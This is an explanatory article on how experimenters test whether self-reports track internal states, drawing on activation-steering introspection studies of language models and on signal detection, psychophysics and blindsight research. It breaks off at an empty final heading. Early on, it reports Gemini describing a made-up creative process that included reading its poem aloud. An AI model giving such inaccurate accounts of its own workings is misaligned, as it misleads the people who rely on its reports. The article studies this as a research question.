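# Testing whether self-reports track internal states in people and language models: controls that present a different cue

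## Why is a correct "yes" not enough to show that a report tracks a state?

A self-report is a statement by a person or a language model about its own state or about what influenced its answer, such as "My tooth hurts" or "I chose the blue coat because it looked warmer". Psychologists and doctors rely on self-reports because they often have no other direct way to learn about a pain, a memory or a doubt. In daily life, people rarely question self-reports. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that when somebody claims to be thinking about dogs, listeners typically take the claim to reflect something about that person's underlying cognitive state.

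Language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, now produce sentences of the same kind. Their training text includes many people's descriptions of their own minds, so a model can generate a fluent account of an inner process whether or not that process took place. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing before it answered. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that imitation of human self-reports is by far the most plausible explanation.

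That account is easy to dismiss because it was false, but correct reports are harder to judge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the network design behind most current models). The description is accurate, but the model may produce it only because training taught it the phrase, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore asks for grounding as well as accuracy, meaning that the description would have to change if the internal state were different.

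### What it takes to track a state

An internal state is a condition inside the respondent, such as a sensation or an intention in a person, or a pattern of activity in a model's network. Comșa and Shanahan prefer "internal" to the more usual "mental" because people associate mental states with consciousness, which they do not want their definition to imply. A report tracks a state if it differs reliably between cases where the state is present and cases where another state, or none, is present.

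A working thermometer tracks temperature in this sense. The philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reliabilist Epistemology*). A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, in a room that the heating keeps at 20 degrees, gives only correct readings, but they carry no information about the temperature. The fault shows only when the temperature changes, for example when someone opens a window. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden likewise argue in *The concept of validity* that a psychological test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes.

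The thermometer tracks temperature but feels nothing, so evidence of tracking is not evidence of consciousness. Lindsey likewise leaves subjective experience aside. Tracking is also separate from sincerity. A person can be honest about why they chose a coat and still be wrong, and a liar who answers "no" whenever a light was on and "yes" whenever it was off gives reports that track the light perfectly. An experimenter who notices the reversal can use those reports to tell whether the light was on.

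Tracking also doesn't require special inner access. In a second case study, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They argue that a correct estimate can depend causally on the setting, through the text the model has already written. They count this as a minimal form of introspection. Lindsey would not, because he requires the causal route to stay inside the model. Both views require the report to vary with the state, which can be tested without settling what counts as introspection.

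### Crossing what happened with what the question names

To find out whether a report changes with a state, an experimenter has to change the state. With people, this mostly means changing the stimulus, because, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, an experimenter cannot set a specific internal representation in a person and then ask about it. The applied cue is what the experimenter does on a trial, such as showing a picture, giving a hint or, in a language model, adding a pattern to its internal activity. The queried cue is the one named in the report question. The two can differ, and a crossed design uses every combination of them.

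| | Question: "Was it X?" | Question: "Was it Y?" |
|---|---|---|
| X applied | match | mismatch |
| Y applied | mismatch | match |
| Nothing applied | sham | sham |

A correct "yes" fills one of the two matching cells. On its own, it has several explanations that don't require the report to track the state, and the other cells are there to rule them out.

A correct "yes" may come from a respondent who says yes to everything. Experimenters can test for this with sham trials (called catch trials or blank trials in human research), in which they go through the full procedure but apply no cue. A respondent who always says yes will say yes on these trials too.

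A respondent may say yes whenever anything unusual happens. Sham trials can't rule this out, because nothing unusual happens on them and the respondent correctly says no. Mismatched trials can test it, because something does happen but the question names something else. If the respondent says yes as often on these as on matching trials, the respondent has noticed an event, but the answer carries no information about which event it was. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the related worry that language models' success at noticing interference with their internal states may reflect generic anomaly detection. Detection (reporting that something was there at all) is enough to get the matching and sham trials right, even though a yes/no question that names a cue appears to test identification (reporting which thing it was).

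Fully crossing the cues also rules out explanations that a single added mismatched condition would leave open. If the experimenter applies only X and asks sometimes about X and sometimes about Y, more yeses to "Was it X?" might just mean that the word X gets more yeses than the word Y, whichever cue was applied. If the question always names X while the applied cue varies, more yeses after X might mean that X is a stronger stimulus than Y and produces more yeses to any question. With all four combinations, each question follows each applied cue, so the experimenter can subtract out both effects.

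### Applying a cue inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in the network at any moment are its activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

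Researchers can edit a model's activations while it runs by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept such as cats, to the residual stream. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) built each vector from pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about a concept and the other asking it to talk about anything. They used the main direction in which the activations differed as the vector for that concept, and added it in layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model. To check that a vector represented its concept, they left it on while the model wrote, and the "cat" vector made the model discuss cats unprompted.

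An experimenter can change a model's hidden activations without changing the prompt, so the wording can be identical on matching and sham trials. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this kind of intervention. Lindsey's study used it on Anthropic's Claude models, asking them whether they noticed an injected thought.

The experimenter need not even wait for the model to write its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the token right after "The answer is". A convenient summary is the log-odds of yes:

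log-odds of yes = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

The logit difference is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". It is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the model leans towards "no". Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy*, prefers it to a plain probability because the same shift in logits can change the probability a little or a lot, depending on where the model starts. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a model that starts at −2 and rises by 4 goes from 12% yes to 88%. A model that starts at −10 and rises by the same amount reaches only 0.25%, and anyone counting written answers would see no effect.

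Log-odds also make the subtraction in the crossed design exact, on one condition. Write L(X, Y) for the log-odds of yes when the experimenter applies X and asks about Y. The effect of a match is then

½ [L(X, X) + L(Y, Y) − L(X, Y) − L(Y, X)]

If the question about X raises the log-odds of "yes" by a fixed amount whatever is applied, that amount is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If applying X raises the log-odds by a fixed amount whichever question is asked, that amount cancels too. Both cancellations require the effects to be additive, which can't be taken for granted in a network with dozens of layers.

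### Sensitivity and the willingness to say yes

Psychologists faced the problem with counting yeses long before language models existed, and they usually handle it with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory for the yes/no task. Some trials contain a signal and the others, called noise trials, do not. A "yes" is a hit on a signal trial and a false alarm on a noise trial. The hit rate is the proportion of signal trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of noise trials that do.

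In signal detection theory, every trial gives the respondent some amount of evidence, such as how loud a tone seemed or how familiar a word felt, and the respondent says yes when the evidence passes a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises both hits and false alarms. A high hit rate may therefore come from sharp perception or from a low cutoff, and we can't tell which from the hit rate alone. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example that people have higher thresholds for reporting swear words than neutral words. This may be because the mind shields itself from unpleasant stimuli, or because people are reluctant to report a swear word that was not there.

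The theory separates the two with a pair of formulas:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% roughly −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence on signal trials and on noise trials, measured in units of their spread. At zero the respondent cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, locates the bar relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means a cautious respondent who leans towards "no", and a negative c means one who leans towards "yes". In Stanislaw and Todorov's own illustration, 93.32% hits and 30.85% false alarms correspond to z values of 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. (Some authors drop the minus sign from c, which reverses its meaning.)

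The same formulas apply to language models, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when models act and when they hold back. A model's criterion can change with the prompt. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple classification tasks and sometimes warned in the prompt that one of the two answers carried high risk. All three models shifted their criterion, c, in a way consistent with the warning. A prompt that makes a false "yes" sound risky could therefore lower a model's hit rate without changing what it can detect.

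d' is free of the bar's influence only if the evidence follows a bell curve on both kinds of trial, with the same spread. Yes/no data cannot test that assumption; graded ratings can. Forced choice, where every option asserts a cue, avoids the bar altogether.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher injects concepts into a model and runs 50 trials of each of three kinds. The model answers "yes" in 30 trials (60%) when the question names the injected concept, and in 29 (58%) when it names a different concept. It never answers "yes" in the sham trials.

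If we first treat the sham trials as noise, the false-alarm rate is zero, which has a z of minus infinity, so the calculation needs a correction. One common rule replaces zero with half a trial, here 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind, whether or not any count is zero. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the two rules in simulations and found that the log-linear rule was generally less biased and that its errors were always underestimates of d'. The choice makes almost no difference here. The z of the 60% hit rate is 0.25 and the z of the corrected 1% false-alarm rate is −2.33, so d' is about 2.6.

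Now take the mismatched trials as noise. The z of 58% is 0.20, and d' is about 0.05.

By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, which relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, a d' of 2.6 means that a matching trial would give stronger evidence than a sham trial about 97% of the time. A d' of 0.05 means that it would give stronger evidence than a mismatched trial only 51% of the time. The model detects that something happened, but its "yes" is almost no evidence of which concept it was. A study that ran only the two most obvious kinds of trial, injection and no injection, would have reported only the d' of 2.6.

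The criterion, c, also changes, even though both calculations use the same 30 "yes" answers to the matching questions. It is about +1.0 when sham trials serve as noise, which indicates a cautious respondent, and about −0.2 when mismatched trials do, which indicates a slight bias towards "yes". A value of c is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which trials served as noise.

Both values of d' are uncertain. Zero false alarms in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which would lower the large d' to 1.8. Zero in 500 trials would raise it to 3.3 after correction. A large d' against shams therefore depends partly on how many shams the researcher ran, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a low false-alarm rate can make a model's d' look high without better discrimination. The small d' rests on a difference of one answer, and with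 50 trials of each kind its margin of error is about half a unit either way, so a modest ability to tell the concepts apart could go undetected. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a unit would take well over a thousand trials of each kind.

### Models have habits when they talk about themselves

After initial training on text, developers train a model further to behave as a helpful assistant. This post-training rewards some ways of answering over others, including answers about the model itself, and it can greatly change how readily the model says "yes".

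*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured this on Google's Gemma3-27B. The base model, before post-training, claimed to detect an injected thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and, at all but the highest steering strength, on 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one. Its d' was therefore roughly zero, even though it often said yes. The post-trained model never claimed a detection without an injection, but at a moderate steering strength it detected only 10.8% of real injections. The researchers suspected that post-training had taught it to deny having thoughts or internal states, so they removed the direction associated with refusing requests from its activations. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%.

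They read this as evidence that refusal habits had been suppressing true detection, which seems right, but it is less clear whether the model also became more sensitive. Its d' after the change is about 1.8. Its d' before the change depends on the true false-alarm rate behind the reported "0%". A rate of 1% would give a d' of 1.1, and a rate of 0.1% would give about 1.85. If the rate was 0.1%, sensitivity did not increase, and the whole gain came from a lower threshold for answering "yes".

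*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, deliberately changed how readily a model answered "yes". It computed the difference between internal states that led towards "no" and those that led towards "yes", then added that difference to the activations on concepts that had not been used to compute it. Under one prompt, this restored correct reports of the injected concept. Under another, adapted from Lindsey's, the model reported more detections but still failed to name the injected concept.

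## How did psychophysics and blindsight research separate seeing from saying?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how sensations depend on physical stimuli. One of its oldest tests goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist E. H. Weber. The experimenter touches a person's skin with both points of a pair of compasses at once, and the person says whether they feel one point or two. The smallest gap at which people reliably feel two points is used to measure how fine their sense of touch is at that spot.

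A person who knows that compasses have two points can answer "two" every time and seem to have very sensitive skin. So experimenters mixed in trials where they applied only one point and asked the same question. German psychologists called such a trial a *Vexierversuch*, from a verb meaning to tease or puzzle. The English term, catch trial, now also covers trials with no stimulus.

A single point is a better control than no touch, because it exposes people who say "two" whenever they feel anything. But Tong, Mao and Goldreich (2013), in *Two-Point Orientation Discrimination Versus the Traditional Two-Point Test for Tactile Spatial Acuity*, conclude that the traditional test still contains an unintended non-spatial cue, and that people do spuriously well when the points are close together. One point might feel sharper than two, for example, even if both feel like a single spot. Tong and colleagues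 recommend asking people which way a pair of points is oriented. Every trial then has two points, so the trials differ in little except orientation.

### Yes or no, or which of two

Psychologists once explained errors on catch trials with a sensory threshold. They believed that a stimulus below the threshold produced no perception, so a "yes" when no stimulus was present had to be a guess. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, removed the need for a threshold. As Michel and Lau explain in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), even a very small increase in a stimulus has an effect that shows up over enough trials. If a person consistently denies such a stimulus, the likely reason is a high criterion (c in the formulas above). Someone who denies seeing a stimulus may have perceived it consciously and set a high bar for saying so. The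 philosophers Phillips and Block, who debated unconscious perception in print, call this difficulty the "problem of the criterion".

Forced choice avoids the problem. In its two-alternative version, the experimenter presents a light in one of two places or time intervals, and the person has to say which, with no option to answer "neither". The person can pick the place or interval that produced more evidence, without deciding whether it was enough to count as a light.

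The evidence is on average d' higher in the interval with the light. In each interval it varies from trial to trial with a spread of 1, so the difference between the two intervals varies with a spread of √2. The person is right whenever that difference is above zero, which gives

d' = √2 · z(proportion correct)

Two hypothetical observers, A and B, are equally sensitive to a faint light (d' = 2), but A has a neutral criterion for reporting it and B has a very cautious one.

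| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion, c | 0 | 2 |
| Says "yes" to a light | 84% | 16% |
| Says "yes" to a blank | 16% | 0.1% |
| Correct yes/no answers, with equal numbers of lights and blanks | 84% | 58% |
| Correct forced choices | 92% | 92% |

B has exactly the same evidence as A but demands more of it before saying yes. B therefore denies seeing 84% of the lights, yet picks the right interval 92% of the time. This difference doesn't show that B perceives the lights unconsciously.

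In principle, d' shows this, because the yes/no answers give a d' of 2 for both observers. In practice, an experimenter who ran 100 lights and 100 blanks would probably get no false alarms from B. The log-linear correction would then put B's d' at about 1.6, while forced choice would still give 2. A very cautious observer can therefore seem more sensitive in forced choice only because there were too few blank trials. Graded answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely", reduce the problem because they provide several cutoffs to compare instead of one extreme one.

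Forced choice in this strict sense also differs from a task with one stimulus and two permitted answers, such as "horizontal" and "vertical". That task doesn't allow the answer "no", but a person may still prefer to say "horizontal".

### Detecting a stimulus and knowing which one it was

The pattern that B produces once persuaded psychologists that people have a second, hidden mind. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), recounts experiments from 1898 onwards in which people complained that they could see nothing because the stimuli were too dim or too far away, but then guessed what they were well above chance. Boris Sidis took such results as evidence of a "secondary subwaking self". Later critics such as Eriksen proposed that people had a conscious impression that was strong enough to guide a guess but too weak for them to acknowledge.

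A task that scores detection and identification separately makes the critics' proposal precise. The experimenter shows a faint line on some trials. The person says whether there was a line, then guesses whether it was horizontal or vertical, even if they said there was no line. Macmillan modelled this task in 1986 with two kinds of evidence, one for each orientation.

B's numbers fit a simple version of the model. Suppose a horizontal line raises the evidence for "horizontal" by 2 and leaves the evidence for "vertical" unchanged, and both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. B reports a line only if one of the two exceeds 3, the same cautious threshold as before, but always names whichever orientation has more evidence. B then denies seeing about 84% of the lines but still names the right orientation on 91% of those trials. One signal produces both results, so the calculation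 doesn't require a separate unconscious process.

In a wrong-stimulus trial, the perceptual version of a mismatched trial, the experimenter shows a vertical line and asks about a horizontal one. Comparing responses to horizontal lines with responses to blanks tests detection, while comparing them with responses to vertical lines tests identification, if the two lines are equally easy to notice.

### Confidence as a second report

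A person can also report how sure they are of an answer. These reports track accuracy if confidence is higher after right answers than after wrong ones. A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor measure of this, because it also depends on how willing the person is to say "sure" and how easy the task is.

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d' in 2012 to remove both influences. The measure assumes an ideal observer who bases confidence on the same evidence as the answer, without losing any of it. Meta-d' is the d' this observer would need to produce the real person's confidence ratings. If a person's answers have a d' of 2 and their meta-d' is also 2, their confidence makes full use of the evidence. If their meta-d' is 1, their ratings separate right from wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with half the sensitivity.

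The meta-d' calculation relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, including that evidence follows bell curves and that criteria stay fixed. If a person's standard for "sure" drifts during the session, meta-d' falls even if they have full access to the evidence. A low meta-d' therefore shows that confidence tracks accuracy poorly, but not why. Phillips reports that Maniscalco and Lau listed several possible explanations, including an unconscious stream of processing, evidence that fades or picks up noise after the first answer, and a standard for confidence that is less stable than the standard for the answer.

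### Patients who point at lights they deny seeing

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. Each hemisphere's V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field. People who lose V1 in one hemisphere say they are blind in the opposite half, and standard eye tests give the same result. But these tests have patients press a button when they see a light, so a patient with a very strict criterion for reporting a light would also appear blind.

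In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost reported that patients who were blind in half of their visual field could move their eyes towards a light in that half when told to. According to the review *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, the patients said they were not aware of the light and suggested that they had responded by chance.

A year later Weiskrantz and colleagues published experiments with DB, a man with damage to the right V1, who reported seeing nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the experiments. DB first moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When he reached for the position with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for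 larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. This ability to respond to things he reported not seeing became known as blindsight.

The method came from research on animals, which can't describe what they see. *Roots of blindsight* notes that forced-choice tasks like those used in animal studies revealed abilities that patients did not acknowledge. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (2013) defines blindsight experimentally as above-chance performance on forced-choice tasks without conscious awareness, which researchers typically measure with a yes/no question. The definition therefore compares a forced-choice task with a yes/no task, the same two kinds of task that produced B's two scores.

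Some of the patients' discriminations also relied on simpler cues than they seemed to. When Weiskrantz later showed DB figures whose component lines had matching orientations, such as triangles with straight or curved sides, DB's performance fell to chance. He had probably told X from O by the orientation of their lines rather than by their shapes. In a red/green task, DB based his colour answers on how strongly he detected the patch, saying "green" when he had a stronger feeling that something was there and "red" when he felt that nothing was.

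Alexander and Cowey found something similar in 2010 with a patient known as GY. As Phillips describes their experiments, GY could identify a patch as red or green almost perfectly, but not at all when the experimenters uncovered it slowly. He told red from blue correctly 92% of the time when the patch appeared suddenly, but only 48% of the time, which is chance, when he closed his eyes and opened them after it had appeared. Alexander and Cowey concluded that blindsight is restricted to detecting events that stand out to different degrees. If red stands out more than green, a person who detects only how much something stands out can still get the colour right, so a wrong-stimulus trial can fail in a way that a blank trial can't reveal.

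### Monkeys with a "no light" answer

A monkey can't say that it sees nothing, so Cowey and Stoerig gave it a response that means the same thing. Their 1995 experiments used macaques without V1 in one hemisphere, and *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the first, a monkey started each trial by touching a square in the middle of a screen. A light then flashed in one of four corners, and the monkey got a reward for touching that corner. The monkeys chose correctly more than 90% of the time, even for flashes in the affected half of the visual field.

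In the second task, some trials had no flash, and the monkeys had to touch a large white square in the unaffected half on those trials. Monkeys with intact brains located the flashes and touched the square on blank trials. The monkeys with lesions also touched the square after flashes in the affected half, as if nothing had appeared. In Cowey and Stoerig's follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), all three monkeys again treated a light in the affected half as a blank, although it was bright enough for them to detect in the other task.

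This looks very much like a report of blindness, but a strict criterion for reporting a flash could also produce it. A monkey that sees no flash on its good side can infer that the flash was on the other side, which leaves only two corners to choose between. With two alternatives, 90% correct corresponds to a d' of about 1.8, and an animal with that sensitivity and a strict enough criterion would classify almost every flash as a blank. In the earlier experiments most flashes appeared on the good side, which would have encouraged a strict criterion on the bad side. Later experiments spread the flashes more evenly and the monkeys still chose the square, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

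Mole and Kelly objected in 2006 that the two tasks differ in more than the extra response. Remembering what to do on a blank trial takes more working memory, and this may have focused the monkeys' attention on the good side. The monkeys might then have consciously seen the flashes in the first task and missed them in the second. Allen-Hermanson finds a lasting deficit in memory and attention implausible, given which part of the brain was missing. But he accepts that Cowey and Stoerig's experiments do not establish blindsight on their own, and he proposes having the monkeys perform both tasks for the same flash.

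He also points out that it is odd for the monkeys to stop touching the flashes, since they had shown that they could find them and would still have earned a reward for touching them. If blindsight alone could guide their hands in the first task, it is unclear why it didn't in the second. A cautious criterion doesn't explain this well either, because the monkeys missed out on rewards by being cautious.

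Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, came closer to a fair comparison by using identical stimuli in a forced-choice and a yes/no task and measuring sensitivity separately from bias. They trained two macaques with V1 damage on one side to answer with eye movements. In the affected half of the visual field, sensitivity was significantly higher in forced choice. The unaffected half, tested with barely visible stimuli, showed no such gap. A fixed high criterion for answering yes can't explain a difference in sensitivity, although the two tasks still made different demands on the animals.

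### Two ways of testing GY

Yoshida and Isa's design followed one that Azzopardi and Cowey used with GY in 1997. GY lost almost all of the V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight, and describes himself as having no vision on his right. In one forced-choice task by Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz, a black disc flashed three times in one of two 600-millisecond intervals. At two positions in his blind field, GY picked the right interval on 98% and 97% of trials. He also reported awareness on 65% and 62% of them, which suggests that he could consciously detect some stimuli in his blind field.

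Azzopardi and Cowey tested whether GY's forced-choice successes and yes/no denials came from one signal and a cautious criterion. They measured his sensitivity in both tasks with the same stimulus. In the yes/no task, they used several levels of response to estimate sensitivity without assuming that the evidence was equally spread on trials with and without a target. They then compared the tasks using the rule behind the formula above, which says that applying the yes/no formula for d' to both tasks should give a forced-choice value √2 times the yes/no value. People with normal vision followed this rule, but GY's forced-choice sensitivity for static targets was significantly higher than the rule predicted from his yes/no answers.

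In *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), Azzopardi and Cowey also tested GY with moving targets. His criterion was about 2 in the yes/no task, as high as the invented B's, and about 0 in forced choice. For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so the shift in criterion was enough to explain why he denied stimuli in the yes/no task that he could pick out in forced choice. For static targets, his sensitivity still differed between the tasks.

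The result for static targets is therefore the better evidence that something other than caution separated GY's choices from his reports. Phillips doubts the √2 rule behind this result, because a review by Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney found little reason to accept it in general. Michel and Lau reply that a general fault in the rule would not explain why it held in GY's good field and for moving targets in his blind field, and failed only for static targets in the blind field.

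Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later suggested another explanation. Signal detection theory assumes that a person keeps the same criterion from trial to trial. If the criterion wanders with a spread of s, measured in units of the evidence's own spread, then

apparent yes/no d' = true d' ÷ √(1 + s²)

A person with a true d' of 2 and an s of 1 would appear to have a d' of only 1.4 in the yes/no task. Forced choice would still give 2, because the person compares two intervals and needs no fixed criterion. The order of GY's answers contained patterns consistent with a wandering criterion. One signal may therefore have been enough for static targets too, but this doesn't explain why his criterion would have wandered for static targets and not for moving ones.

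### Is a patient's "no" only a cautious answer?

Campion, Latto and Smith argued in 1983 that blindsight is just poor vision, and that patients seem blind in one task and not in another because they apply different criteria. Phillips developed this into the view that patients consciously see whatever they can discriminate, but the experience is so unlike ordinary sight that they hesitate to call it seeing. The patient GY described motion in his blind field as "a black shadow moving on a black background", and someone with that experience might well answer "no" to "Did you see it?"

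The best support for Phillips comes from experiments that kept the stimulus the same and changed the question. In 2001, Stoerig and Barth presented a bright light at many places in GY's blind field and told him to respond when he saw something. He responded almost only to lights near the centre of his vision, where some of the corresponding cortex had survived. When they told him to respond when he was aware of something, he responded to the same light across large parts of the field. Weiskrantz had reported much the same of a patient called EY in 1980.

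More answer options had a similar effect. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi first asked a patient, SL, whether she had seen a stimulus or guessed, and later gave her a four-point scale from no experience to clear experience. Phillips reports that "guessed" had covered both no experience and weak experience. When SL chose "no experience", she discriminated at chance, as Phillips would predict if all her ability came from vision she was at least faintly aware of.

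Michel and Lau point out that SL performed at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time. She therefore can't have been reporting awareness of the features she was judging. They suspect that patients may notice effects of the stimulus, such as their own eye movements, and learn to take them as a sign that something appeared. This would also explain why GY pressed for "aware" but not for "see", since he would have known that something was there without consciously knowing what it was.

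Here, as in wrong-stimulus trials, a person can detect a stimulus without identifying it. Michel and Lau argue that if a patient is aware only that something happened, that awareness can't explain how the patient tells one stimulus from another. This is less of a problem for Phillips where the discrimination depends on how much a stimulus stands out, as GY's colour judgements seem to have done. A vague impression of strength would be enough for those judgements, but not obviously enough to tell which way something moved, which GY did almost perfectly in some conditions.

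Michel and Lau rely most on a comparison of GY's two visual fields. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in his good field until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. If the evidence had been the same on both sides and only his criterion had differed, it would have had to be about 1.7 units higher on the blind side, a large but not impossible shift for someone whose yes/no criterion was about 2.

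General caution or tiredness can't explain the difference, since the comparison was within one person and one experiment. GY was also just as willing to bet money on his answers for the blind side as on the good side, so he knew he was doing well overall. But his high bets followed his correct answers less closely on the blind side. He seems to have been less able to tell whether he was right on a particular trial.

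Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. Two drivers can be equally good at telling when a traffic light means stop, even if one is colour-blind and relies on the light's position while the other can't perceive shapes and relies on its colour. GY might likewise have used something on his blind side that he didn't count as seeing, and so applied a stricter criterion to it. Michel and Lau consider this ad hoc unless someone can show that the different experience does something besides explain the missing reports. They also cite evidence that people with normal vision struggle to keep separate criteria for different locations.

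In a further test, Persaud and Cowey showed GY a pattern in the upper or lower part of one visual field, and told him either to choose the part that contained it or to choose the other part. On his sighted side he could do both, and did better as the pattern got stronger. On his blind side, with a strong pattern, he chose its actual location 64% of the time when told to choose it and 62% of the time when told to choose the other part. The review *The nature of blindsight* (2022) describes the second result as chance performance, but choosing the wrong part 62% of the time means that the pattern's position was still guiding his choice.

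Persaud and Cowey took this as proof that the information was unconscious, because GY would otherwise have used it to avoid the pattern. Phillips suggests instead that GY chose the side that gave the stronger impression unless he saw the pattern, in which case he chose the other side. With a strict criterion for "seeing", he would hardly ever have switched. Reversing the task does not remove the criterion, which now governs whether he switches instead of whether he says yes.

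### Where the criterion sits

Phillips and Michel and Lau agree that GY's yes/no criterion was high, but disagree about what it was a criterion for. Phillips treats it as a standard that a person applies to an existing experience when deciding how to answer. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which no experience arises. If blindsight patients have a high perceptual criterion, their "no" is cautious but also accurately reports that they had no experience.

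We can't use c to choose between these views, because it is calculated from the answers alone. Michel and Lau therefore turn to cases in which a change in c is hard to explain by a change in how the subject answers. Jin and Glickfeld used light to alter the activity of V1 neurons in mice on unpredictable presentations, which shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on sensitivity. The mice could not have changed their strategy quickly enough to explain this shift. The experiment shows that a shift in c can begin in the visual system, though not that this happened in GY.

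Phillips prefers his account partly because it needs only one criterion, and partly because patients' reports changed with the wording of the question and the answer scale, which seem much more likely to affect how people answer than what they see. This is good evidence about lights that patients acknowledged once the question changed, but weaker evidence about the static, low-contrast stimuli on which Michel and Lau rest their case. Michel and Lau also ask how awareness could ever differ between two conditions with equal sensitivity if every difference in criterion counts as a mere habit of answering. If awareness could not differ in such cases, blindsight would be impossible by definition.

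Researchers can use self-reports as evidence without settling this whole dispute. A patient's "no" can reflect a strict criterion for saying "yes", so an experimenter can't take it as evidence that a state is absent without also measuring sensitivity. The same caution applies to language models whose answers contradict information in their activations. Above-chance guessing shows that the stimulus influenced the choice, but not what the person experienced. GY's forced choices tracked the static targets better than his yes/no answers did, whichever account of his experience is right.

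### Masked stimuli and normal vision

Patients like GY are rare, and no two have the same injury, so researchers have looked for the same gap in people with intact brains. They often use masking, in which a second image shown just before or after a brief target makes the target hard to see. Lau and Passingham found two timings at which people identified a masked shape equally well but reported seeing it at different rates, an effect they called relative blindsight.

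Jannati and Di Lollo later pointed out that the two timings look different. With a delay of 33 milliseconds the target and the mask fuse into one object, and with 104 milliseconds people see two. People can still tell from the fused object which target was shown, but they are less willing to say that they saw the target. Kahneman had described this difficulty in 1968 under the name criterion content, the aspect of an experience that a person consults when answering. The experimenter may take "no" to mean that the person saw nothing, when the person meant only that they saw no separate shape.

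In 2015, Peters and Lau tried to avoid such judgements altogether. People judged the orientation of a masked pattern in each of two intervals, though only one contained a pattern, and then bet on the judgement they were more confident in. Because they had to choose one of the two, a general reluctance to claim confidence could not affect the result. If people could perceive orientation without any awareness, they should have judged some patterns above chance but bet on them at random. Peters and Lau found no evidence of this, and people's bets matched those of an ideal observer.

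The result fits the contrast that Lau and others draw between masking, in which awareness falls along with performance, and blindsight, in which they think the two do not fall together. Phillips takes it as another reason to doubt unconscious perception in general. His *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021) analyses the experiment and argues that researchers should assume a single conscious process until the data rule it out. However, confidence is not the same as experience. A person could bet correctly because one guess felt better than the other, without having seen a pattern in either interval.

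In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a doubt about matched comparisons. It makes sense to ask whether height helps in basketball while holding skin colour constant, but not while holding bone length constant, because taller people just are people with longer bones. If consciousness were related to signal strength in that way, it would make no sense to match the signal and look for a remaining difference in consciousness. Michel and Lau answer that signal strength and consciousness dissociate in blindsight, so they can't be the same thing. Schwitzgebel thinks this is too simple, and their answer depends on the reading of blindsight that Phillips rejects.

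## Which controls showed that people can misreport the reasons for their choices?

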